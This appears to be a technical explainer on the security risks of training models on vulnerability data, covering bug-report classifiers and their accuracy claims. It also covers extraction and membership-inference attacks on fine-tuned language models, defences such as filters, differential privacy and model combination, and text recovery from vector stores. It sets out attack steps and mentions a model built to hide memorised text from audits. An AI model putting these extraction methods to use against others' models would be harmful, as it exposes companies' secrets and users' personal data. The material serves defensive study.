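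Other organisations' issue reports also contain secrets. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub issues for words such as "key" and "token", and confirmed 5,881 secrets by hand. They judged each secret from its context and did not test whether it still worked. Bug reports accounted for 32.4% of the leaks. None of the 50 software practitioners they surveyed used an automated tool to look for secrets in issue reports.

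Using only titles also removes most of what makes the sample record dangerous, because the steps to reproduce the flaw and the code of the fix never enter the dataset. But if the title is "No permission check for invoice", a reader could still learn that invoices have an access problem, and a large set of labelled titles would show which products have the most security bugs. The dataset still needs protection, though leaking it would do less damage than leaking the full reports.

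Before training, Pereira and Christiansen also deleted file paths, common words, numbers and every word that occurred fewer than five times in the whole dataset. The last rule was probably meant to reduce clutter, but it would almost certainly also have removed any password that someone had typed into a title.

### How the classifier scores a title

The dataset contained 1,073,149 titles from 2015 to 2018, and 552,073 of them concerned security. To turn a title into numbers, the researchers used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word the value

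f · ln(D / N),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the title, D is the number of titles in the dataset and N is the number of titles that contain the word. Rare words therefore get higher values than common ones. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight that it has learned for that word, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability:

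p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The calculation below for the sample record uses invented weights, a dataset of a million titles and a constant of −2. It leaves out "no" and "for" because they are too common to be informative.

| Word | Titles that contain it | TF-IDF value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permission | 10,000 | 4.61 | 0.60 | 2.76 |
| check | 100,000 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| invoice | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

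The products add up to 3.34, so z is 1.34 and p is 0.79. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the title as a security report.

Anyone with such a model's file can read the weight of every word. A high weight on the name of an internal component would reveal that an unusually large share of that component's reports concern security. Because the weights combine many titles, they reveal little about any single report, and the model is much less likely to leak a particular flaw than a language model that has memorised some of its training texts.

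Pereira and Christiansen compared logistic regression with two other methods. Recall is the share of security reports that a classifier finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-security reports that it wrongly flags. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen security report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-security report.

| Method | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
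|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.9826 | 0.9353 | 0.0735 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.9779 | 0.9189 | 0.0769 |
| AdaBoost | 0.9143 | 0.7018 | 0.0774 |

### The "99 percent" claim

Microsoft announced that its model distinguishes security bugs from other bugs "99 percent of the time" and identifies the critical ones 97 percent of the time. The published results for the title classifier suggest that far fewer alerts are correct than these figures might imply.

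If a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 300 concern security, the classifier finds 0.9353 × 300, or about 281, of the security reports and wrongly flags 0.0735 × 9,700, or about 713, of the others. Only 28% of its 994 alerts are right, because ordinary reports are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

This problem hardly shows in Microsoft's test because slightly more than half of the titles concerned security, so about 93% of the alerts are right. Real trackers contain a much smaller share of security reports. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, 2026) uses a dataset from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which 808 of 41,940 reports concern security. With the same error rates as in Microsoft's test, only 20% of the alerts on that tracker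 would be right.

The 99% is also the share of all reports classified correctly, not the share of alerts that are right. In the example with 10,000 reports, a program that never flagged anything would classify 97% of them correctly. A classifier that got 1% of the security reports and 1% of the others wrong would flag 297 reports correctly and 97 wrongly, so about 75% of its alerts would be right.

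The title classifier classifies about 93% of the reports correctly, both in Microsoft's test and in the example, which is lower than the 99% Microsoft announced. Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how it measured the 99%. The production system may have used more information than the titles, or the figure may come from a different measure.

A classifier with many false alarms can still be useful. The security team in the example reads 994 reports instead of 10,000 and misses 19 of the 300 flaws.

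### What leaving out the text costs

Sawadogo, Guimard and colleagues (2021), in *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning*, tested titles and full reports on the same data. They collected 5,028 security reports and 9,336 others from open-source projects and tried a range of learning methods. To compare them, they used the F-score,

F = 2 · P · R / (P + R),

where P is precision, the share of alerts that are right, and R is recall. The best classifier reached 0.71 on titles and 0.97 on full reports. Almost all of the difference came from recall. With only titles, the classifier found 58% of the security reports, compared with 96% when it had the full text. Descriptions without titles scored almost as well as full reports, so most of the useful information is in the part that Microsoft's researchers could not use.

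The true loss from using only titles may be smaller, because most of the security reports came from Red Hat's bug tracker and most of the non-security reports from an existing research dataset. A classifier could partly learn to tell the two collections apart by their style, and a long description gives it more clues than a title. Microsoft's much higher recall on titles does not show how large the loss is either, because Pereira and Christiansen had 75 times as many reports.

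A company could instead keep the full text and remove the secrets. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned models for finding secrets and reached an F-score of 94.49% on their benchmark, but 81.6% on issues from 178 other repositories, so some passwords would probably slip through into the training data. Even with every password removed, the text could still contain steps to reproduce an unfixed flaw. Titles may well be the better choice for sorting incoming reports, since a missed flaw still goes to a developer as an ordinary bug. A model meant to find flaws in code needs much more detail.

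### Random errors in the labels

Bug trackers contain many wrong labels, often because the person who files a report doesn't recognise a security problem. Pereira and Christiansen tested how much these errors matter by flipping labels at random in the training and tuning data, but not in the test data.

In one experiment, Microsoft's researchers relabelled some of the security reports as ordinary bugs, to imitate a company where every report counts as ordinary until an expert looks at it. The AUC of logistic regression fell by 0.003 with a quarter of the security labels wrong, and by 0.007 with half of them wrong. In another experiment, they flipped labels in both directions, and the AUC fell by 0.011 with a quarter of all labels wrong. Performance became noticeably worse when more than 30% of the labels were wrong for logistic regression, and more than 40% for the other two methods.

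Random errors do so little harm because they don't favour any particular kind of report. Suppose 10,000 titles contain the word "overflow" and 9,000 of them concern security. Flipping a quarter of all labels at random leaves 6,750 of the 9,000 with the security label and adds it to 250 of the other 1,000. The label is then on 7,000 of the 10,000 titles, so the word still clearly indicates security. Flipping half of all labels removes all the information in them, and the AUC drops to 0.5, the same as guessing.

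However, the AUC only measures whether security reports score higher than others, so it can be high even when the scores are all too low. If half of the security reports are wrongly labelled, the model learns probabilities about half as high as they should be. A title that should score 0.9 gets 0.45, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. A company therefore needs a small set of carefully checked labels to choose the threshold, even if it can tolerate errors in the rest.

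These results don't apply to deliberate label changes, such as changing only the labels on reports about invoices. Pereira and Christiansen left deliberate changes to future work. Checking samples, as Microsoft's experts did, is a good way to find widespread errors, but a random sample of 1,000 titles from this dataset would have only about a 4% chance of including any of 40 titles with altered labels.

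### Company data and public data

A company that wants to classify its bug reports can train a model on its own records or use a general model that wasn't trained on them. Soltaniani and colleagues compared both approaches on five open-source projects. For each project, they trained small models on the older half of the reports and tested them on the newer half. They also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the newer reports, with instructions but no training.

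On Chromium, which had 371 security reports to train on, one of the small models found 79% of the later security reports, and 84% of its alerts were right. Gemini found 91%, but only 9% of its alerts were right. The other four projects had 24 to 82 security reports for training, and the small models missed most of their later security reports. Averaged over all five projects, the best small model found 36% of the security reports and 75% of its alerts were right, while Gemini found 74% and 22% of its alerts were right. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

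A company's own bug records seem to help a lot if there are enough of them. A small model can also run on the company's own computers, which avoids sending every new bug report to an outside supplier. But the company must then protect the training set and the model.

Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025), in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*, asked a similar question about code. They worked with Würth Phoenix, an Italian software company that has a large business management system written in the programming language PHP, and fine-tuned the code model CodeBERT to recognise vulnerable functions. They built three datasets:

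| Source of the code | Functions | Marked as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 21 popular open-source projects | 206,647 | 48,797 (24%) |
| 19 open-source business management systems | 238,161 | 21,579 (9%) |
| 8 projects of the company | 64,333 | 6,149 (10%) |

CodeBERT had an F-score of 70.7% when Mock and colleagues trained and tested it on the company's code. That model missed many more vulnerabilities in open-source code. They also trained a model on popular open-source projects, after removing enough harmless functions to match the number of vulnerable ones. It found more of the vulnerabilities in the company's code than any model trained on that code, but it raised more false alarms and had a lower F-score. Mock and colleagues suggest that the open-source projects contain a wider variety of flaws and coding styles.

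AI-DO, a tool for the company's code reviews, uses the model trained on popular open-source projects. When a developer proposes a change, AI-DO extracts the functions that the change affects, runs the model on them and comments on the proposal if it finds a suspicious one. A thief who copied this model would learn nothing about the company's past flaws, because it was trained only on public data. The comments are more sensitive, since they point to possible flaws in the company's code.

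All the labels in the study came from two static analysers, programs that search code for known patterns of mistakes, so the models learned to imitate the analysers. The analysers would probably not have flagged the missing ownership check in the sample record, because they have no information about which customer is supposed to own an invoice. The company's own bug reports contain this kind of information, which is the best argument for training on them.

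Thirteen of the 15 members of the development team answered a questionnaire about AI-DO. One of the two operations specialists thought it could catch problems before release, while the other was the most negative respondent and wanted more detection rules. The software architects wanted the tool to show the type of flaw and the lines responsible. The team leader found it too imprecise because vulnerabilities often span several lines and classes. The security expert was only moderately enthusiastic, which the researchers attribute to specialists' fear for their jobs, though he may just have doubted the tool. The questionnaire recorded opinions and did not measure whether AI-DO helped the team find more flaws. One of the researchers also already knew the participants.

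Würth Phoenix also limited what the researchers could publish. They left repository addresses and commit identifiers out of the company's dataset, which makes it harder to trace a function back to its source. Someone with a copy of the company's code might still be able to match the remaining details to it.

### Finding flaws that nobody has labelled

Bug trackers usually restrict access to a report only after someone has marked it as a security matter. Until then, everyone with an ordinary account can read it, and in an open-source project the public can too. Sawadogo and colleagues describe a Firefox user who reported that an overlong page title made the browser crash at every start. Four days later, a comment mentioned that people were calling it a remote attack, and the flaw received a CVE identifier the next day.

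A classifier can find such reports for an attacker as well as for the project. In *Beyond CVEs*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simion (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the Chromium reports and applied it to gRPC, a widely used framework that lets programs on different computers call each other. Simion set a high threshold of 0.95 to reduce false alarms, and the model flagged 232 of the 9,906 closed issues in gRPC's public tracker.

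A security expert from a CVE Numbering Authority then examined all 232 and judged that 52 of them described potential CVEs. The US National Vulnerability Database listed only 11 CVEs for gRPC at the time, none of which matched the 52. The project's developers had put their security label on three of the 52. Three of the 52 had known exploits. Most were of moderate severity, and the average score was 5.3 out of 10.

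Someone looking for these flaws would have to read about 190 issues to find each one without the model, but only four to five flagged issues with it. The issues were closed, so the developers had probably fixed many of the flaws. But users who don't know that an update fixes a vulnerability have less reason to install it quickly.

The total number of unlisted flaws in gRPC is unknown because the expert did not examine the other 9,674 issues. Some of the 52 might not receive a CVE identifier, since one person made all the judgements and no numbering authority formally processed them. Simion's model did much worse on four projects written mainly in Java, where it found between 15% and 23% of the security reports. Chromium and gRPC both use C++, and many of their flaws are memory errors that Java largely prevents.

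A thief could search a stolen copy of the invented company's bug tracker with a model trained on public reports, but the model might do poorly on accounting software. The company's own classifier would probably work much better, because it has learned the words the company's developers use. If it performed as well as Microsoft's, it would narrow 10,000 stolen reports to 994 and keep 281 of the 300 that describe security flaws, including some that nobody had marked as such. The company should restrict access to the classifier as strictly as to the tracker, and store the two separately. It can also run the classifier on the tracker, have its security team read the flagged reports, and restrict the ones that describe real flaws before anyone steals them.

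## Recovering sensitive details from a model fine-tuned on threat reports

A language model fine-tuned on complete reports may reproduce parts of them in its output, unlike Microsoft's classifier, which learned from bug titles and produces only a score. Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CTIGuardian* by fine-tuning a model on threat reports, which describe attacks and the tools and servers behind them. They recovered email addresses, IP addresses and other details from the model's output.

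Several organisations might pool their threat reports, logs and vulnerability data to train a shared model, and someone at one of them could then use it to recover another's internal addresses, open ports or unpatched software versions. A model trained on a single company's vulnerability data carries a similar risk if more people can query it than can open the company's bug tracker.

### The extraction experiment

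The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, for five epochs, or passes through the data, on public CVE descriptions to give it background knowledge. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model for 14 epochs, each on a different dataset. The first dataset has 5,093 records, which the researchers built with GPT-4 from published notes on hacking campaigns. They used it to train the model to name the CVE and CWE that match a description of a flaw. The second has 12,945 sentences from threat reports, each with the identifier of the attack technique it describes.

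The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers removed addresses and other sensitive details from the training text with automatic tools. They assumed that an attacker has this redacted version but not the original.
2. They gave each model openings taken from the redacted text and let it continue for up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. They searched the output for five kinds of detail and compared what they found with the original training data, counting only exact matches.

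The leakage rate for one kind of detail c, such as email addresses, is

L(c) is the percentage of all items of kind c in the training data that were extracted.

If the training data contained 200 email addresses and 30 of them turned up in the output, the rate would be 15%. The measured rates were:

| Kind of detail | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 12.15% |
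| Email addresses | 13.64% | 12.90% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.92% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 18.46% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 20.43% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues think that ports and software versions leaked so often because the same ones appear in many records.

### How much the model could have guessed

Port 80 is the standard port for web traffic, so a model that has never seen the reports can name it too. The formula also counts a match anywhere in the training data, even if the port comes from a different report than the one whose opening the attacker used.

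The first dataset probably contained few ports. The paper gives no counts, but it reports that 19.23% of ports leaked without a defence, and 7.69% and 1.92% with two versions of one. These rates match 10, 4 and 1 out of 52. If ten of the 52 were standard ports, such as 80, 443 (encrypted web traffic) and 22 (remote login), a model could reach 19.23% from general knowledge alone. At the rate for IP addresses, seven ports would have leaked instead of ten, so the differences between the kinds of detail may be mostly chance.

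The obvious baseline for leakage is to give the same openings to a model that never trained on the reports and count the details it gets right. *CTIGuardian* has no such baseline. It compares the first model with a version trained without the CVE descriptions, but only on how well each names CVEs and CWEs.

The baseline, meaning the share of details a model gets right without having trained on them, can be high. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for the email addresses of 100 people whose addresses it had never trained on, and it got 13 right. Many email addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name, which the question contained. The set-up is too different from *CTIGuardian* for a direct comparison, but a leakage rate of about 13% for email addresses is hard to interpret without a baseline.

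IP addresses are better evidence. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so few exact matches will be lucky guesses unless the reports mention standard addresses such as 127.0.0.1. However, the reports were public, so Llama-2 may have seen some of them during its original training.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues also write that they computed the loss only on the model's answers. In the second dataset the answers are technique identifiers, so training would not have rewarded the model for reproducing an email address in the sentence before the answer. Either this description simplifies what they did, or many of the second model's matches came from somewhere else. If the description is accurate, the invented company could take a similar precaution with a model that only has to label code as safe or vulnerable, by computing the loss only on the label.

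The experiment assumes that the attacker has a redacted copy of the training data, which an outsider would not normally have, though a contractor or partner might. An attacker targeting a vulnerability model could use published CVE descriptions instead, because the internal record of a flaw may well begin with much the same words.

Llama-2 is also an old model, and 14 epochs is a lot of training, whereas Li, Rabbi and colleagues trained their code models for two. *CTIGuardian* is therefore fair evidence that a fine-tuned model can repeat details from its training data, but it doesn't reliably show how often a current model would do so after ordinary training.

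### Planted strings and exposure

Researchers get around the guessing problem by planting canaries, random strings that nobody could know without the training data. The invented company could add a made-up record that mentions a test server called inv-482913, with the six digits drawn at random. After fine-tuning, it computes the probability that the model gives to each of the million possible names and ranks them. The exposure of the canary is

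exposure = log₂(N / r),

where N is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the true one. If inv-482913 ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and in the middle of the list it is 1 bit. A model that never saw the record ranks the names in an order that has nothing to do with the true one, which gives an average exposure of 1 / ln 2, or about 1.4 bits.

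In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) inserted canaries of three random words into a set of mathematics abstracts, three times each, and trained Llama-2-7B on the set for five epochs. The average exposure was 28 bits, which places a typical canary among the most probable one in 268 million strings. Exposure on data the model had not trained on was 1.4 bits, the same as chance.

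An attacker may be unable to extract a canary even if its exposure is high. The company already knows the canary when it computes exposure, but an attacker has to make the model produce it.

### How often a detail has to appear

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured extraction directly. They took 800 email addresses and phone numbers, put each into the training data between one and 50 times, and mixed the resulting 8,450 examples with 75,000 others. They then trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 for three epochs on four small models. The attacker in this test knows the text that comes just before the address and asks the model to complete it. The table gives the share of addresses and numbers that came out:

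| Model | Once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The original test used different addresses at each frequency, so Noor and colleagues repeated it on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 addresses at every frequency. Extraction rose from 0% to 98% as the frequency increased, which confirms that repetition itself was responsible.

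A model can leak a detail that appears only once in its training data. In a separate test with training settings chosen for the best task performance, Gemma-3-1B leaked 29.8% of the addresses that appeared in only one example, though the result varied widely between training runs. The task also made leaks more likely than in a model trained to find flaws, because almost half of the ordinary examples taught the models to pick out and repeat personal details.

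These figures make the rates in *CTIGuardian* more believable. Over 14 epochs, a model is trained 14 times on a detail that appears in one record. Noor and colleagues trained for three epochs, so their models were trained 15 times on addresses that appeared five times in the data. Between 0% and 46.9% of those addresses were recovered, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and data.

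In the invented company's corpus, the steps to reproduce the invoice flaw appear in one record. The name of the internal lookup function appears in most of the forty records about missing ownership checks, so it is much more likely to leak than those steps. Details of the company's recurring mistakes are therefore at the greatest risk of leaking.

Noor and colleagues also tested whether exposure predicts which planted items an attacker can extract. Exposure distinguished extracted items from the rest with an AUC of only 0.689. A company can use canaries to check whether its model memorises anything, but it also has to attempt extraction to find out what leaks.

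An audit can miss stored text if the party that trained the model is dishonest. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a model that reproduced a stored text word for word after one particular prompt, although standard loss-based audits found nothing wrong. An outside training service could hide a company's records in this way and retrieve them later, much as a supplier could tamper with a base model to steal its customers' training data.

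### Recognising a record that was in the training data

In membership inference, the simplest clue that a text was in the training data is a low loss, since training lowers it. But common code has a low loss in any model, so a better attack compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model that did not see the dataset:

ratio = p_tuned(text) / p_reference(text).

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the word "return" a probability of 0.6 at some point in the invoice function, and the reference model gives it 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, which is almost no evidence that the function was in the training data. If the reference model gives the name of the internal lookup function a probability of 0.0001 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.2, the ratio is 2,000. The attacker multiplies the ratios of all the tokens and concludes that the invoice function was in the training data if the product is above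 a threshold. According to Segal and colleagues, this is the best possible test under certain assumptions.

The public base model is a convenient reference for an attacker. Segal and colleagues cite LoRA-Leak, an earlier attack on LoRA adapters that uses the base model this way and reaches an AUC of about 0.77. Such an attack would be most useful to a thief who has both the source code and the adapter. The thief could first read the functions with high scores, since these probably once had a flaw, but many would be false alarms.

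Some published results on membership inference overstate what the model reveals. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, compared several scores based on sampling text from a model with a method that never queried the model, and that method did as well or better. Maricato considers word-for-word extraction the real risk and found it concentrated in code, though some prose was also extracted. The study used models that had not been fine-tuned, so it does not show how a fine-tuned model would behave, but the finding about code may be relevant because a labelled vulnerability corpus consists largely of code.

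### What a thief learns from the weights

Someone who queries the company's model over the network leaves a log and may run into limits or filters. A thief with the adapter avoids these controls and can also compare the fine-tuned model with its public base model.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a comparison that does not require any guess about the training data. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method takes the difference

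Δ(v, x) = logit_tuned(v, x) − logit_base(v, x).

A program runs the base model and the fine-tuned model over ordinary web pages, notes which tokens' scores rose the most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among them. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score than the base model does, even on pages about something else. The method still worked when two thirds of the fine-tuning data was unrelated text. It can also group the tokens by topic. For a model trained on cakes and Python comments, one group contained baking terms, another contained programming terms, and a third consisted mostly of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

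Kocher and colleagues built the method for auditors who want to know what a model has learned, but a thief could use it too. On the invented company's adapter, the list might include "invoice", "owner" and parts of the lookup function's name. The thief could use these as openings for an extraction attack. On models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases, so it would probably miss much of a varied vulnerability history.

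Weights may also reveal the mix of subjects in the training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several subject areas by comparing the weights before and after training. The estimates were off by as little as 4.6 percentage points on average for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. If the method also worked for types of flaws, a thief could tell whether a company's records were mostly about access checks or memory errors.

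*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that searches for data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the original data. It requires the starting weights and some knowledge of the training procedure. Because the method produces a substitute for the training set, it is of little use to someone who wants the company's actual records.

### Details that come back after more training

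A model can still reveal old records after a company trains it on new material. Li, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the published emails of Enron, a US energy company, and then on unrelated text. The model could still give 42 of 100 target addresses.

Their attack, *Sleeping Secrets* explains, uses only the model's own output:

1. The attacker asks the model for many people's addresses and collects the answers, right or wrong.
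2. The attacker keeps the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. The attacker trains a new LoRA adapter on those 50.

After this, the model gave 63 of the 100 addresses. The same adapters made no difference to a model that had never trained on the target addresses, which stayed at 13, so the attack had recovered information from the earlier training. The attack still recovered 57 addresses when the people in steps 1 and 2 were in neither the original training data nor the test. Across six models, it increased the number of addresses recovered by between 6 and 21.

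The attack worked much less well when the researchers paired names with random strings, which follow no pattern. It also gained almost nothing after they had trained a model to stop giving the target answers. In one version the number of recovered addresses rose from 71.0 to 71.3, and in a stricter version it stayed at 32. Exact server names are closer to random strings than function names that follow the company's conventions, which are more like email addresses. The attacker must also be able to train the model further, which normally means having the weights.

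### Redaction and deduplication

The simplest defence is to remove sensitive details before training. However, tools that find names and addresses miss unusual formats, which are common in threat reports because writers often put brackets around the dots in an address so that nobody opens it by accident. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, left parts of such addresses in the text even after they added their own search patterns. Presidio also replaces each item with a label such as "email address", so an attacker can see what kind of detail was removed. Segal and colleagues note that attackers can often reconstruct removed names from the surrounding text.

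Redacting sensitive details such as passwords from vulnerability records leaves the flaws themselves in the text. A company that also removed the descriptions of its flaws would have little left to train a model on.

Noor and colleagues' table supports deduplication, which removes repeated items. Reducing a detail from ten appearances to one would have cut extraction from Gemma-2-2B from 88.1% to 0.8%. A company can easily remove exact copies, such as a bug that three people reported in the same words. But the forty records about missing ownership checks describe different flaws that mention the same function. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found the same problem with common ports and software versions, and concluded that removing the repeats would make the model less useful.

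The company could replace the name of the lookup function with a different random name in each record. This would prevent the model from memorising the real name, but also from learning that calls to this function need a closer look.

### Filtering the model's output

Batan Arachchige and colleagues propose a defence, *CTIGuardian*, that leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. A separate language model refuses questions that seem intended to extract sensitive details. If it allows a question, it also checks the answer and removes any of the five kinds of sensitive detail. The researchers gave this second model a few examples instead of training it, and tried both OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open model Mistral-7B.

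With GPT-4o mini, neither fine-tuned model leaked IP or email addresses, but the two models still leaked some ports (1.92% and 1.37%) and software versions (6.67% and 5.38%). The first model leaked more with Mistral, at 7.69% of ports and 9.68% of software versions. Checking only the questions would not have been enough, because GPT-4o mini wrongly passed 10.43% of the harmful openings in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 from the first dataset. The two checks together took 2.28 seconds and cost 0.008 cents per query.

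The researchers tested the filter with the same attack they had designed, and nobody tried to get around the filter. It removes every port and software version, including those in public CVE entries. An assistant that cannot say which versions of a product are vulnerable would be of limited use to a security team. With GPT-4o mini, an outside supplier also receives the unfiltered answers.

The description of the invoice flaw contains none of the five kinds of detail, so a filter for them would let it through. The company could instead use examples to instruct the second model to block descriptions of unfixed flaws, but that model would need an up-to-date list of the flaws to recognise them, and the list would also need protection. No output filter helps against a thief with the weights, who can run the fine-tuned model without it. Che and colleagues make the related point that filters against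 word-for-word copying hide memorisation without removing it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let M be a randomised training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

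A small ε means the two datasets lead to almost the same models, so nobody can learn much about the one record from the result. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. The usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates the change each example would make to the weights, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. No single example can therefore change the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

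Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a model trained without the sample record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the invoice flaw when an attacker asks about it. If the company adds the record, that chance can rise by a factor of at most e, to about 2.7 in 1,000.

The guarantee covers one record, and the same flaw may appear in several. If five records describe the invoice flaw, the limit applies five times, once for each record added:

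e · e · e · e · e = e⁵ ≈ 148.

The chance could then rise from 1 in 1,000 to 148 in 1,000. The factor for k records is e^(kε), which comes to e⁴⁰ for the forty records about missing ownership checks. That number has 18 digits, so the guarantee gives them no useful protection.

Che and colleagues show that multiplying the factors overstates one measure of the risk. The measure is how much adding the record to the training data can raise a memorisation score between 0 and 1, on average. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.46 for one copy. For five copies, multiplying the factors gives 0.99 and their exact formula gives 0.93, so the guarantee is still weak.

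They also work out how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy can protect it. Let H be the difficulty of the secret in bits, so that an attacker without the model has a chance of at most 2^(−H) of guessing it in one attempt. Someone who gets m attempts has a chance of at most m · 2^(−H), and the model can raise this by a factor of e^ε. To keep the chance below a level τ (of at most one half), it is enough that

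H ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m / τ).

If ε = 1 and an attacker has ten attempts, a secret needs 1.4 + 10.0 = 11.4 bits of entropy to keep the chance of a correct guess within 1%. The six random digits in the name inv-482913 have 19.9 bits, which is enough if they appear in one record. They are still safe with five copies, which raise the requirement to 17.2 bits, but not with ten, which raise it to 24.4. A standard port has perhaps two or three bits, so no setting of ε makes it hard to guess. The formula assumes δ = 0, which DP-SGD does not achieve, so in practice it is only a guide.

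In Noor and colleagues' experiments, DP-SGD prevented extraction much better than its formal guarantee requires. With ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, even for addresses that appeared 50 times. The guarantee for 50 copies is a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out extraction, so the result is specific to the attacks and models they tested, and stronger attacks might succeed. Scaling down the training updates without adding noise was less reliable. It delayed extraction in two of the models, but at 50 repetitions it raised the extraction rate for Gemma-3-1B from 61.7% to 83.3%.

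This came with a large loss in quality. One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about a third right. LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4% on this task, and VaultGemma-1B fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing. Gemma-2-2B fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%. Most of the losses were smaller when the training settings were chosen separately for each model.

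A company could treat all records about one flaw, or one function, as a single unit and limit their combined effect on the weights. This would restore the guarantee for repeated flaws but require more noise. Differential privacy prevents a model from learning anything that depends on a few records, while letting it learn what many records have in common. The model could therefore still learn the company's recurring mistakes, which the company trains it to capture.

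### Combining two models

Segal and colleagues propose a defence that preserves more of the model's quality. The company splits its training data in two, fine-tunes one model on each half, and answers questions by combining the two models. If only one model was trained on a secret, combining it with the other can keep that secret out of the answer.

Suppose two models predict the next character of a secret, which is one of ten digits. The model that memorised the secret gives the right digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the other model gives every digit 0.1. An older method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales them to add up to 1. The right digit then gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 9 · 0.01), or 0.53, which is far above chance, because the first model's high probability for the memorised digit lowers its probabilities for all the others. Segal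 and colleagues correct for this by dividing each probability by the geometric mean of that model's ten probabilities before taking the smaller value, which reduces the right digit's probability to 0.15. At each step, they also keep the result for only the ten tokens that matter most and use the base model's values for the rest.

In tests, the protection reduced the average exposure of the canaries from 28 bits to 1.4, the same level as data the model had never seen. An attacker could extract a complete ten-digit identity number in 73% of cases without the protection and in fewer than 0.1% with it. The model's next-token accuracy did not fall.

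The method requires that each secret appear in only one half of the data. This is easy to arrange for the sample record, but the forty records about missing ownership checks would all have to go into the same half. The other model would then be trained without them, and combining the two models would suppress what the company wanted the tool to learn. The company also has to store both fine-tuned models, and a thief who copies them can query each one separately, without the protection of the combination.

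## Recovering text from a vector store

A vector store normally holds the full text of every record, so an intruder only has to open it to read them, whereas extracting a record from a fine-tuned model takes work and often fails. Some organisations therefore keep the text elsewhere and store only the embeddings, since these look like meaningless lists of numbers. Attackers can often reconstruct a short passage from its embedding, so this protects the text less than it seems to.

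### What a vector store keeps

The program that fills a vector store first cuts each document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few sentences, and computes one embedding for each. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, describe a stored record as having four parts: an identifier, the embedding, the original content and a label. The chunk with the steps to reproduce the invoice flaw might look like this:

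| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-3127, chunk 3 |
| Embedding | 768 numbers |
| Text | Log in as any user, request one of your own invoices, replace its number with someone else's; the service displays that invoice |
| Label | CWE-639, invoice service, unfixed |

Anyone who sees only the label already learns that the invoice service has an unfixed access flaw.

If the company cuts each of its 5,000 records into four chunks, the store holds 20,000 embeddings. At four bytes per number, their size is

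20,000 × 768 × 4 = 61,440,000 bytes, or about 61 MB.

With 1,000 characters per chunk, the text adds another 20 MB. An intruder with a 100 Mbps connection could copy all of it in under seven seconds.

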